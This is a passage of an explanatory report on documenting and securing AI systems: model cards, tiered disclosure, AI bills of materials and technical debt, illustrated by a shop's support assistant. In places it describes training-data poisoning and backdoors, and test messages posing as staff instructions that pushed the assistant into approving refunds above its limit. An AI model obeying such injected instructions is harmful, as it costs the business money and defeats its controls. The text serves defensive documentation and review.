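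These figures do not show a trend, because the 2022 counts covered everything on one website, including thousands of hobby projects, while the 2025 scores covered a selection of 50 models. Across the studies, technical details are much better documented than weaknesses.

Language models can help write the missing cards. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, used a language model to draft cards for 48 popular models from their files and research papers. Of the drafts, 54% were entirely correct, and the rest typically had one inaccurate section. The errors were mainly speculation and citations that did not support the text. The researchers had chosen models with unusually good documentation, so a poorly documented model would probably be harder to describe accurately. Newer language models may make fewer mistakes, but where nobody recorded a source,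 the correct entry is still "unknown", because a plausible guess is worse than a blank. The shop could have a language model draft the description and intended use, and take the dates, hashes and permissions directly from its own systems.

### How much to disclose

A detailed model card helps a buyer choose a model and helps a defender respond to a warning, but an attacker can read it too. Developers also have commercial reasons to withhold details. Mamirov and colleagues note that disclosing data sources or training methods can give away a competitive advantage.

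Graf and colleagues give a security argument for keeping training data secret. Projects with open data publish their sources and filtering tools, so an attacker can check in advance whether a poisoned comment would pass the filters. They add that nobody has yet measured how much this helps an attacker.

Some evidence suggests that secrecy wouldn't help much. Hu and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew nothing about the model's design, the rest of its training data or its later training, and the backdoor still worked. The expired-domain attack does depend on a public list of addresses, but users also need that list and its hashes to notice a changed image. A defender who receives a warning about a website can do little without documentation of data sources, which an attacker often doesn't need. For data from the public web, the case for publishing sources and dates looks stronger than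 the case for withholding them.

Failure modes are different because if the shop published the exact wording that tricks its assistant into approving a large refund, customers could use it the same day. The shop can disclose that the weakness exists and withhold the wording until it has fixed the problem.

System prompts fall somewhere in between. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection, contains what are described as full prompts from OpenAI, Google and xAI products. It is weak evidence that any particular text is genuine, but the shop would be unwise to rely on a secret prompt to protect its refunds. It should keep passwords and secret phrases out of the prompt and enforce the 100-euro limit in the refund tool, so that publishing the prompt would do little harm.

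One answer to the dispute is tiered release, in which different readers get different amounts of detail:

| Readers | What they receive | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Intended use, base model, hashes, public data sources with dates, review date and a contact for reporting problems | Attackers can read it |
| Buyers and partners under contract | Private data sources, permissions, test results and types of failure | Someone has to vet each reader, and small buyers may get nothing |
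| Assessors and the incident team | Exact wording of successful attacks, full change logs and unresolved weaknesses | A leak does the most damage, and access has to work in an emergency |

The EU's AI Act already divides the documentation of general-purpose models in a similar way.

Tiers take work to maintain. Three separate documents will soon become inconsistent, so it is better to keep one record, label each field with its permitted readers and generate the three versions from it. Tiers also exclude outsiders who could find problems. The people who compared xAI's explanation with its published prompts had no contract with the company, and they could not have found the discrepancy under a stricter system. Staff may also restrict embarrassing facts and cite security as the reason. Requiring a written reason and a review date for each restricted field would make that harder.

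A developer that refuses to publish its training data sources could still answer specific questions, such as whether it collected anything from a given website between March and May. That would meet most of a defender's needs. But an attacker could ask the same question to find out whether their poisoned data had been collected, so the developer would have to know who was asking.

### A security section for the shop's assistant

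The security section of the card for release 12 might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date | Release 12, live since 8 May | Everyone |
| Base model | Open-weight model, version 2; hashes in the signed manifest. Training data unknown: the developer publishes no list of sources | Everyone |
| Public training data | Public help-desk collection, downloaded 11 February, 09:20 to 10:05 UTC. Anyone with a free account could post | Everyone |
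| Private training data | Support conversations, exported from the ticket system on 3 March. Customers wrote about half of the text | Partners |
| Guardrails | Refunds above 100 euros go to a person. Only the system prompt enforces this | Incident team |
| Permissions | Reads customers' names and addresses, opens tickets, issues refunds. The refund tool has full access to payments and needs refunds only | Incident team |
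| Known failure modes | In April, 6 of 200 test messages posing as staff instructions obtained refunds above the limit. Not fixed; wording in the restricted test file | Incident team |
| Outside services | Difficult questions go to an outside model, sometimes with personal data | Everyone |
| Retention | Conversation logs for 90 days; training data and weights for as long as any model derived from them is in use | Partners |
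| Prompt | Version 9; changes in the prompt log | Partners |
| Next review | 8 August, or after any change to the model, data, prompt or tools. Owner: head of support | Everyone |

Partners could normally read the entries on guardrails and permissions. The shop has restricted these entries because, together with the failure mode, they explain how to steal money. Once the shop caps payments in the refund tool and narrows the tool's access, it can move both entries to a tier that more people can read.

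The shop cannot fix the base model entry by itself. It can ask the developer for a list of sources, choose a better-documented model for the next release, or write down why it accepts the risk. If the developer later publishes its sources, the shop should add them to the entry with the date it received them and note that the developer's statement is the only evidence for them.

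## Machine-readable bills of materials for AI

The shop wrote its release 12 card for human readers, and a program cannot reliably search such cards when every supplier uses different headings. A software bill of materials (SBOM) records facts about components in fixed fields, so a program can check the components against a list of known flaws. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) extends this to models and datasets. The shop still needs the card, because fixed fields are poorly suited to explaining that only the system prompt enforces the refund limit.

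### What an SBOM holds

An SBOM lists the components of a program, the components of those components, and so on. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) sets out 17 data fields but creates no legal duties. CISA and 17 partner agencies published it on 29 July to replace an American list from 2021.

Nine of the fields describe the SBOM itself, including its author, date, format and signature, and the tool that produced it. One records the stage at which the SBOM was generated, because an SBOM made from source code can differ from one made by analysing the finished program. The other eight fields give each component's name, version, producer, licence, identifiers, hash, hash algorithm and dependencies.

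Matching relies mainly on the identifiers. A package URL (PURL) combines a component's source, name and version in one line. The shop's payment library might have the PURL `pkg:pypi/payment-library@2.3.1`, where `pypi` refers to PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages. An older scheme, Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), names the same library differently, so CISA advises listing every identifier a component has.

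The 2021 list covered only top-level dependencies. The new one also covers indirect dependencies, which goes further than the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. When a library is found to be faulty, a company can use an SBOM to confirm that its product doesn't contain the library, but only if the SBOM is complete.

A bill of materials should show whether missing information is unknown or withheld. When a flaw is found in a library, a supplier that knows it uses that library can check for the flaw, even if it has kept the library's name secret.

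### Matching an SBOM to a vulnerability notice

Suppose the payment library's maintainers find a flaw in every version before 2.4.0. The shop would learn about it like this:

1. The maintainers report the flaw, which receives a CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly known vulnerability.
2. Databases such as the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and the open-source database OSV publish the affected package and versions.
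3. The shop's scanner compares that entry with the identifier and version of every component in its SBOMs.
4. It finds version 2.3.1 in release 12 and follows the dependency links from the library to the refund tool and the assistant.
5. Staff check whether the assistant uses the faulty part of the library, then update it or switch off the refund tool.

A supplier can help with the last step by publishing a machine-readable security advisory, commonly in the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX) or Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) format. The advisory might state that a product contains the library but never runs the faulty part, which would save customers an emergency update.

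The matching can fail without any error message. If the shop's SBOM calls the library "pay-lib" and gives no PURL, the scanner finds nothing and the release looks safe. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) also warns that different SBOM generators often produce different lists for the same software.

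Radanliev and colleagues' own system looks up each dependency in both NVD and OSV, using PURLs and CPEs. They measured a match precision of 96.2% in a simulated research environment. Precision is normally the share of reported matches that are correct, so it does not count missed vulnerabilities, which are usually more dangerous than false matches.

### The G7's elements for AI

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI" in collaboration with the European Commission. Seven agencies took part, including Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and Italy's National Cybersecurity Agency (ACN). The group had outlined the idea a year earlier in *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The new list is voluntary, and France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, expects it to change as AI develops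 (*Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence*, 2026).

The list has 50 elements in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What it covers | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself | The data team generated it on 8 May |
| System | 9 | The whole system, its components and its data flows | Difficult questions go to an outside model |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, hash, origin, training and limits | Weights version 3, fine-tuned from the open-weight model |
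| Datasets | 10 | Each dataset's identity, origin, sensitivity and licence | Public help-desk conversations, written by strangers |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Software and hardware needed to run the system | The library that loads the weights |
| Security | 4 | Controls, certifications, security contacts and links to known vulnerabilities | A filter on customers' messages |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Security test results and operating figures | 6 of 200 test messages obtained refunds above the limit |

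All 17 of the general SBOM fields have a counterpart in this list. Ten are in the metadata cluster, and the other seven are listed as properties of a model. The remaining 33 elements cover areas such as training methods, data sensitivity and the flow of data between components. The ordinary software in an AI system still needs its own SBOM, because the G7 elements supplement the general fields.

The two lists define a dependency differently. In CISA's general list, one component depends on another if it needs the other to operate. The shop's fine-tuned weights can run without the original model's files, so this definition would leave out the link between them. The G7 definition also covers a component that is "largely derived" from another. If that link is recorded, the shop can find every model that might have inherited a flaw from the original.

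The dataset cluster includes a hash but no field for the algorithm that produced it, although CISA calls the algorithm critical for making a hash useful. It also has no field for a dataset's version or collection date, though the shop can record the date under provenance. System prompts have no separate element either, so the shop would have to list its prompt as a general system component.

In *Driving AI Transparency*, a memo for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Friedman and Leiserson (2026) argue that a list of "minimum" elements cannot serve as a minimum if all of them are optional. They also find some elements too vague for different companies to fill in consistently. "Security controls", for example, could mean anything from encryption to a lock on the server room.

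They propose a shorter starting list to accompany a full SBOM, with nine fields for each dataset and nine for each model, including names, versions, hashes, licences and suppliers. They leave the original sources of the data for later, because suppliers often cannot describe them in a consistent, machine-readable way. This makes the list easier to adopt, but it omits information a defender would badly want. The shop knows where it got its public conversations, so it has no reason to delay recording those sources.

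Many large AI companies treat their training data as a trade secret. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the training data fields in the bill of materials and have suppliers mark the information as missing. They hope that repeated visible gaps and customer pressure will encourage disclosure.

Until companies agree on a common list, one proposal is for buyers to require suppliers to know what is in their products and to answer questions about it. The payment card industry already has a similar rule, which requires an inventory of third-party software components without prescribing its format. The drawback is that buyers have to trust the suppliers' answers.

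### CycloneDX and SPDX

The G7 list specifies what to record but not which file format to use. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both can describe models and datasets as well as ordinary software.

CycloneDX treats a model as a type of component and puts a model card inside the model's entry. Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) defines version 1.7. The project planned to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026, with Ecma's approval expected in December. More than 300 tools support the format, according to CycloneDX.

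SPDX added separate profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0. It also distinguishes the licence a publisher declares from the one the record's author concludes is correct. The distinction is useful when a publisher describes a model as freely reusable on its page but the licence file forbids commercial use.

In *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025), Nathanson, Lee and colleagues compared SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6 with 41 security fields they had designed at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. SPDX covered many of the fields on identity and evaluation, while CycloneDX covered few beyond basic identity. They concluded that CycloneDX focused mainly on software components.

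Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026), in *AIGen*, describe CycloneDX more favourably, noting that it can hold model cards, training settings and the origin of data. The two accounts are compatible because many of the 41 fields are for evidence from security checks, such as a log of unsafe files that software blocked from loading, and a model card is not designed to hold that. Neither format had dedicated fields for this evidence when Nathanson and colleagues compared them in October 2025.

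The shop's choice depends mostly on which format its scanner reads and its customers request. CISA advises organisations to accept any widely used format. A company that converts records between the two formats should check that the model and dataset fields survive, since a converter built for ordinary software might drop them.

### A record for the shop's assistant

The shortened CycloneDX record below is for release 12 and uses the format's component type for machine learning models. The CycloneDX documentation gives similar examples.

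```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "serialNumber": "urn:uuid:7c1d0b52-8e4f-4a36-9b1e-2f60c5d8a913",
  "version": 1,
  "metadata": {
    "timestamp": "2026-05-08T07:30:00Z",
    "component": {
      "type": "application", "bom-ref": "assistant",
      "name": "Support assistant", "version": "12"
    }
  },
  "components": [
    {
      "type": "machine-learning-model", "bom-ref": "weights",
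      "name": "Fine-tuned weights", "version": "3",
      "hashes": [{ "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c41..." }],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [{
          "type": "machine-learning-model",
          "name": "Open-weight base model", "version": "2"
        }]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "datasets": [{ "ref": "support-data" }, { "ref": "public-data" }]
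        }
      }
    },
    {
      "type": "data", "bom-ref": "support-data",
      "name": "Support conversations", "version": "2026-03-03"
    },
    {
      "type": "data", "bom-ref": "public-data",
      "name": "Public help-desk conversations", "version": "2026-02-11",
      "properties": [{
        "name": "shop:who-could-write",
        "value": "Anyone with a free account"
      }]
    },
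    {
      "type": "application", "bom-ref": "refund-tool",
      "name": "Refund tool", "version": "4"
    },
    {
      "type": "library", "bom-ref": "payment-library",
      "name": "payment-library", "version": "2.3.1",
      "purl": "pkg:pypi/payment-library@2.3.1"
    }
  ],
  "dependencies": [
    { "ref": "assistant", "dependsOn": ["weights", "refund-tool"] },
    { "ref": "refund-tool", "dependsOn": ["payment-library"] }
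  ]
}
```

The first four lines identify the format and this record. The "pedigree" entry links the fine-tuned weights to the original model, and the model card links them to both datasets. The last block shows that the assistant depends on the refund tool, which depends on the payment library. The hash is shortened here.

With records like this for every release, a program can find each release that contains the payment library or a model trained on the public conversations. It cannot find the servers running those releases, such as the spare machine with release 7, so the shop still needs its inventory.

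A full record would also include the system prompt, the other tools and the outside model. CISA recommends a new SBOM for each software version. The shop's release software should also generate one whenever the prompt or a dataset changes.

### Three ways to generate a record

One way to create a bill of materials for a model is to collect information from its public page. OWASP's AIBOM Generator takes the name of a Hugging Face model, reads its page and files, and writes a CycloneDX record. ALOHA, a research tool, works similarly. Anyone can use these tools without the publisher's help, but the tools can only collect what the publisher has made public. The shop could use one for its base model, but not for its private fine-tuned version.

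A second way is to record the information as the work happens. AIBoMGen, for example, runs the training itself and signs a record of the inputs and outputs. The system that Radanliev and colleagues built monitors an analysis before, during and after it runs, so it can detect libraries that a program loads only while running, which a list made beforehand may miss. Both systems have to be in place before the work starts.

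AIGen takes a third approach, using a language model to fill in descriptive fields. It gets exact values, such as training settings and test results, from MLflow, a tool for tracking machine learning projects. The language model then reads the project's code and documentation to write entries such as the model's limitations. If one source lacks the information, AIGen tries the next on a list. It warns about missing required fields but still produces the record, so a person has to check the warnings to know whether the record is complete.

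Pepe and colleagues tested AIGen on eight open-source projects and assessed the 124 resulting fields. They rated 59% perfect and 32% good (only minor omissions). The remaining 11 or so had substantial gaps or factual errors. Values copied from structured sources were consistently perfect, but the language model sometimes invented details or missed information in long files.

The researchers had themselves added MLflow to the projects, so a company with untidy training records may get worse results. They also used a fairly small language model, and a stronger one might make fewer mistakes. But a model's limitations often do not appear anywhere in its code, so even a stronger language model could not extract them from it.

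The shop could use one tool to collect details of the original model from its public page, its own training software to record the fine-tuned weights, and a language model to draft descriptions. It should mark each entry that a language model wrote, because the standard SBOM fields identify only the tool that made the whole record. Readers can't use those fields to tell a copied training setting from a generated sentence about safety.

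### What 97,940 generated records contain

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran OWASP's generator on Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads. The generator gave the 97,940 records they analysed an average completeness score of 54.31 out of 100.

The generator checks five categories of fields. Within each, it divides the number of fields present by the total and multiplies the result by the category's weight. The average category results give this calculation:

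| Category | Weight | Average coverage | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total before deductions | 100 | | 57.00 |

The generator then deducts 5% if five or more "important" fields are missing, and 10% or 20% if several "critical" fields are missing. A 5% deduction would reduce the total from 57.0 to 54.15, close to the reported average, which suggests that nearly all the records lost 5%.

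The required fields are the format's name and version and the record's serial number and version. These are the first four lines of the shop's record, and they contain no information about the model. The generator writes them automatically, so every record gets 20 points even if it contains nothing about AI.

In the worst cases, basic component information was 71.5% complete, external references 50% and the model card 6%. A record with all three results would score 46.6 after a 5% deduction, exactly the lowest score Erfan and colleagues report. The average score was less than eight points higher. A file can therefore be valid and get nearly half the available points, yet contain very little that would help in an incident.

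The results for individual fields show what is missing:

| Field | Share of records that contain it |
|---|---|
| Any description | 99.99% |
| A meaningful description | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Datasets | 39.35% |
| Technical limitations | 16.74% |
| Safety-risk assessment | 9.76% |
| Intended use | 0% |

Almost every record had a description, but only 211 descriptions were more than placeholder text. About three in five records lacked the dataset field, which is the most important of these fields for investigating poisoned data. Where the field exists, it might name a dataset without giving the version or download date.

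Some of the gaps come from the generator, which Erfan and colleagues warn may fail to extract information that is on a model's page. This seems to have happened with the intended-use field. None of the 97,940 records had it, yet Mamirov and colleagues found usage information under 97 different headings in just 100 model cards. The metadata scores were also almost identical for every record, which is more likely to reflect how the tool works than what thousands of publishers chose to write. The figures therefore measure how complete the generated records are, and they probably underestimate how much the publishers disclosed.

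The limitations figure, 16.74%, looks more reliable because it is close to an earlier result. Liang and colleagues searched model cards directly in 2022 and found a limitations section in 17.4% of them, although the two studies covered different sets of models.

Records that linked to a research paper were more complete, with 64.93% listing datasets, compared with 35.35% of records without a paper. A buyer comparing two poorly documented models could start with the one that has a paper, though the link between papers and completeness is only a correlation.

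The score measures whether a field is present, not whether its content is true, so a false licence earns as many points as a correct one. An entry as vague as "various public sources" under datasets could also earn credit. A company that chose suppliers by this score would encourage them to fill blanks with guesses. It would do better to check by hand the few fields it would need in an incident.

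A high score also doesn't mean anyone can verify the model. Many of the 269 models that reached the best score, 68.7, were quantized copies in the GGUF format. Liu and Tsai found that none of the popular GGUF repositories they assessed recorded everything an outsider would need to reproduce the file.

### What a bill of materials cannot show

Vulnerability databases were built around software and often have no entries for flaws in models. If researchers discovered that a secret phrase made the shop's base model approve refunds, the flaw might have no CVE number or list of affected versions. The scanner would check the payment library, find no match for the model and report no known vulnerabilities. The model's AIBOM entry would still help once someone heard about the flaw another way, but the shop could not rely on an automatic alert.

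Models behind an API are harder to describe because an organization using one can record its name, supplier and dated version but not a hash of its weights. CISA notes that online services in general change so often that a new SBOM for every update could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. One solution is to let customers request the current SBOM through an API.

A list of parts also doesn't show how those parts could together create vulnerabilities. Nathanson and colleagues concluded this after trying the first version of their AIBOM on an internal AI platform. That version covered ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations, but many answers depended on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and filling in the record by hand took too much work.

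They then built a tool that tests model files and records the results. In a demonstration, it blocked a file in a format that can run hidden code and rejected a weight file after they had changed one byte. A test for contaminated training data was much less convincing, scoring about 0.65 in a trial with 30 items, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. File checks are therefore ready to supplement an AIBOM, but checks for contaminated training data need more work.

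An AIBOM can accurately list the shop's language model, prompt and refund tool without revealing a known vulnerability in any of them. The danger comes from combining them, because strangers can manipulate the model, which controls a tool with full access to payments.

Agents make this harder because parts of the system exist only while it is running. Friedman and Leiserson point out that an agent may start up for one task, borrow someone's permissions, call outside tools and then disappear. An AIBOM made at release can list the software that creates such agents, but not everything they will do.

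The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group considered including an element for a system's level of autonomy. Members agreed this could help people judge the damage from a compromise, but left it out because different countries may deal with autonomy in other ways, including safety rules. They also say that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" and has to be used with tools such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories.

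Adding a field for autonomy would not guarantee that anyone filled it in. OWASP's generator already checks for one, but the field was empty in all 97,940 records that Erfan and colleagues examined. The shop can add its own entry, based on the guardrails and permissions in its model card.

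## Finding technical debt in AI systems

A bill of materials can show that release 12 contains version 4 of the refund tool, but it has no standard field for recording that the developer saved two days by giving the tool full payment access. The shop has to search for shortcuts like this separately.

### Principal and interest

The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992. The principal is the postponed work, and the interest is the extra cost of the shortcut until that work is done. The principal on the refund tool is two days of work. Suppose the payments team spends half a day each month checking that its changes haven't broken the tool. After four months the shop has spent two days on interest and still owes the principal. The principal grows if developers write more code that relies on full access, and a thief who used that access could make the debt far more expensive.

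AI Singapore's *Technical Debt in Building Machine Learning Systems* notes that the comparison with financial debt doesn't hold when teams take on technical debt by accident. The refund developer knew about the shortcut, but someone who copies an insecure example from a website may not realize they are taking one, in which case no comment in the code will record it.

### How machine learning creates debt

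Engineers at Google applied the metaphor to AI in *Machine Learning: The High Interest Credit Card of Technical Debt* (Sculley et al., 2014) and gave a fuller account in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley et al., 2015). They argue that machine learning has all the maintenance problems of ordinary code, plus others that are hard to spot because they arise between components. The papers draw on experience at Google and do not measure how common each problem is, but all of these problems could easily occur at the shop.

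Entanglement is one form of technical debt, in which a change to one input can alter how a model uses all the others. Suppose a shop adds 500 conversations about a dishwasher recall to its model's training data, nearly all of which ended in a refund. The retrained model may become more likely to offer refunds for toasters too, and a test limited to dishwashers would miss this.

An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's output without the knowledge of the people who run the model. For example, a support team's assistant logs a topic label for each conversation, and the marketing team starts sending vouchers to customers whose label is "complaint". When the support team renames the label, the vouchers stop. If reading the logs had required permission, marketing would have had to ask first.

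Data dependencies are harder to trace than code dependencies because few tools track them. For example, the shop's assistant relies on a nightly copy of the return policies. If the web team moves the warranty terms to a page that the copying program does not visit, the assistant loses them without an error message. Correcting a faulty input can also cause errors if the model has learned to compensate for the fault. Sculley and colleagues suggest using a fixed copy of the data until the team has tested the new version, though the fixed copy may go out of date.

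A feedback loop forms when a model influences its own future training data. The shop's next training set will include conversations in which the assistant gave the answers. If the assistant has wrongly told customers that descaling a kettle voids the warranty, the next version will learn the same mistake. Loops can also form through customers' behavior. If the assistant often recommends one kettle, its sales rise, so the website's separate recommendation system promotes it, and more customers then ask the assistant about it.

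Glue code connects components that nobody designed to work together. Sculley and colleagues estimate that at least 95% of the code in a mature machine learning system may be glue code. The shop has several hundred lines that turn the model's replies into refund requests, and they work only if the model writes amounts as "20.00 EUR". A better model that writes "€20" would break them, so the shop keeps putting off the upgrade. A common interface around the model would keep such code in one place.

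Code left over from old experiments is another source of debt. If a developer tested instant refunds and left the code in place behind a switch, one wrong setting could turn instant refunds back on. Sculley and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, whose system lost 465 million dollars in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete experimental code.

Configuration debt builds up in settings, which teams often check less carefully than code. The assistant forwards a question to the outside model when its confidence score falls below 0.6. The data team chose that threshold for version 2 of the weights and never checked it for version 3, which produces lower scores. More questions now go to the outside company, some containing customers' addresses. Sculley and colleagues recommend reviewing settings like code and making it easy to compare them between two models.

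### Debt that came with language models

The shop's system prompt reached version 9 mainly because someone added a sentence whenever a customer got a strange answer. Some of those sentences correct the behavior of a model the shop no longer uses. Sculley and colleagues describe a way to find unnecessary inputs by removing one at a time and measuring the effect. The shop can do this with the sentences in its prompt, but its tests have to include refund requests, because a sentence that rarely affects the answers may still prevent a large refund.

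Other debt comes from depending on suppliers. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) reports comments in open-source projects such as "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3". A tokenizer splits text into the units a model reads, and the developers had written a substitute because the supplier did not offer one. Workarounds like this, along with updates that had to wait for another project's release and postponed hardware tuning, made up 22.4% of the debt classified in the study, but that is only 32 comments, so the exact share is uncertain.

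A version is unpinned when a developer leaves it open, so the software uses the newest one. This saves work at each upgrade, but two copies of the assistant built a week apart may behave differently. One example is the general model name the shop uses in calls to its outside supplier.

Abandoned agents and credentials are easy to overlook because they cause no trouble in daily work. The refund key on the forgotten test copy, for example, keeps working until someone revokes it.

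### What a list of 31 types can do

Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 60 studies and sorted the debt they describe into 31 types in seven classes:

| Class | Types | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Data and libraries | 4 | An unused library is still installed on the live server |
| Model and code | 10 | Marketing relies on the assistant's logs without telling anyone |
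| Algorithms | 3 | The team judges the assistant only by how many conversations it completes |
| Design and architecture | 6 | The forwarding threshold suits the old weights |
| Operations and life cycle | 5 | Nobody knows which version of a dataset went into release 7 |
| Documentation and communication | 2 | The web team moves a page without telling the support team |
| Testing | 1 | No test covers refund requests in other languages |

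Problems with data appear in 27 of the 60 studies, glue code in 18 and inadequate testing in 17. These figures count the studies that mention each problem, not the systems that have it.

The list works well as a checklist for a review, because a team that thinks of debt as untidy code may not otherwise ask about unused libraries or how it measures success. But none of the 31 types specifically covers excessive permissions, forgotten keys or prompts patched by hand, so the shop would have to add its most worrying items itself.

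Technical debt is hard to sort into types. In *23 Shades of Self-Admitted Technical Debt* (OBrien, Biswas and colleagues, 2022), two researchers independently labeled comments from machine learning projects. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 63% in the first round and took four rounds to reach 83%. An organization would do better to spend that time finding out where each debt is and who can fix it.

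### Ways to find debt

Developers' comments are the easiest place to start. Researchers call shortcuts that developers acknowledge in writing "self-admitted technical debt". Searching for words such as TODO, FIXME and HACK takes minutes, but it would miss the refund developer's comment, "restrict this later", which contains none of them.

Some detectors learn from examples and can recognise less obvious wording. *An Empirical Study of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Machine Learning Software* (Bhatia, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) used one that picked out the comment "300 iterations seems good enough but you can certainly train longer". But these detectors can miss many admissions of debt in AI projects. OBrien and colleagues took a detector trained on ordinary software and tested it on 1,255 comments from machine learning code, 35 of which admitted debt. It found 54.2% of the admissions, and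 adding a keyword search raised this to 82.6%.

Detectors also raise many false alarms. Selvanayagam and colleagues checked 377 results by hand and found that 166 of them, or 44%, were not admissions of debt. Another 68 were admissions but were too vague to classify, and many consisted only of "TODO". A team can make its own comments more useful by requiring a reason in each one.

Developers don't admit all of their technical debt. *A Taxonomy of Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Deep Learning Systems* (2024) cites earlier research in which developers in industry admitted less debt than open-source developers, because of company guidelines and worries about their careers. Some admissions are in issue trackers, so the shop should also look there for tickets that somebody keeps postponing.

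Static analysis tools examine code without running it. They can flag duplicated code, unused branches and functions too complicated to test. *Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) notes that comparisons of these tools have found persistent disagreement about what counts as real debt. At the shop, an analysis tool might flag an untidy 900-line file but miss the refund tool's excessive access, because that permission is a setting in the payment system.

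An organization with a software bill of materials can easily check how long each installed library version has been out of date. Age alone proves little, since a library with no release for three years may be finished or abandoned. Similar searches can find API keys unused for 90 days and agents whose owners have left.

An architecture review looks for debt between components. The people who built each part could follow one refund from the customer's message to the bank and ask at each step which assumptions the next component relies on. Sculley and colleagues suggest asking whether improving one model makes others worse, how precisely the team can measure the effect of a change, and how quickly a new colleague can learn the system. They also ask for the complete chain of data dependencies. If nobody at the shop can list every source behind an answer, the system has some technical debt.

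Interviews can uncover technical debt that nobody documented. "What would you be afraid to change on a Friday afternoon?" will probably get more useful answers than "Do you have any technical debt?" The interviewer should not be someone who decides the interviewee's pay. People who are about to leave are especially worth interviewing, because the refund developer could have explained the shortcut in ten minutes.

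### How much debt developers admit, and how long it lasts

OBrien and colleagues collected 68,820 admissions of technical debt from 2,641 machine learning projects. Developers had removed about 27% of them by January 2021. Bhatia and colleagues compared 318 machine learning projects with 318 other projects. In repeated samples of 100,000 comments, the median share containing such admissions was 1.9% for the machine learning projects and 0.9% for the others. Machine learning developers also rewrote their code more, which might explain the difference, but the study could not show that this was the cause.

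Selvanayagam and colleagues repeated the comparison with language-model software, using 477 projects in three equal groups:

| | Language-model software | Machine learning software | Other software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 159 | 159 | 159 |
| Comments that admit debt | 3.95% | 4.10% | 3.23% |
| Median time before a project's first admission | 492 days | 204 days | 1,005 days |
| Median time an admission lasts | 553 days | 401 days | 776 days |
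| Admissions removed by the end of the study | 49.1% | 53.9% | 55.8% |

The gap between machine learning and other software was 1.27-fold, compared with about twofold in the earlier study. Selvanayagam and colleagues think better tools and practices may have narrowed it.

The difference between 3.95% and 4.10% means little. If 44% of the detector's results for language-model software were false, the true rate would be about 2.2%. The researchers did not check results from the other two groups by hand, so their error rates may differ. The machine learning projects are also older than the language-model projects. They come from a dataset covering 2015 to 2021, while the language-model projects date from after November 2022, so developers of the machine learning projects have had longer to add and remove debt.

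Selvanayagam and colleagues also report that developers almost never remove the first admission in a file. In ordinary software, they removed it from only 432 of 10,359 files. This is hard to reconcile with the table, which gives a removal rate of 55.8% for all admissions in that group. The study counted 14,805 of them, so if 9,927 first admissions were still there, developers could have removed at most 33%. The two figures probably count different things, so the claim that early debt is nearly permanent needs more evidence.

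The lifespans are still a useful warning. In language-model software, half of all admissions lasted more than about 18 months, so the refund developer could easily never have done the work put off until "later". A deleted comment does not prove that anyone fixed the problem.

The study also suggests looking first at code for deployment and monitoring, which held about 30% of the debt the researchers could place, and at large changes, where debt tended to last longest. The researchers recommend extra review for any change of more than 500 lines.

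### Debt from AI-assisted coding

Developers now use language models to write much of their code, which could add debt faster than people can find it. Ehsani and colleagues reviewed 31 peer-reviewed papers and 73 practitioner sources, such as company blogs, news articles and forum posts, and reported the two groups separately.

Researchers compared projects that adopted Cursor, an AI coding tool, with similar projects that did not. After adoption, development sped up, static analysis warnings rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 41%. Part of the increase may come from having more code, and a warning is only a sign of possible debt.

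Another study gave seven language models 28,125 pieces of code to complete, and all seven sometimes used outdated library functions. A third study gave the coding assistant Copilot 380 prompts based on TODO comments, and it often copied the TODO into the new code. A search for comments in which developers admit technical debt could therefore also find comments that no developer wrote.

Practitioners worry most about poor code quality, but they also describe two kinds of debt that none of the 31 papers discusses. Nineteen sources mention "governance debt", the continuing work of supervising generated code that may look right but be wrong. Thirteen mention "fast-integration debt", which comes from accepting code before anyone has properly checked it. Both are plausible, but the evidence is mostly opinion and personal experience. More than half of the practitioner sources are company blogs,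 some from firms that sell coding or code-checking tools.

Ehsani and colleagues found no standard benchmark for debt in generated code and no long-term studies of it. Their search ended in January 2026, so the measurements come from older models than those in use now. Newer models may write cleaner code, but developers also use them to write more of it. The shop can get its own figures by running the same checks for a few months before and after it adopts a coding tool.

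### The debt register

A debt register is a list of known shortcuts with enough detail for someone else to deal with them. The shop's might begin like this:
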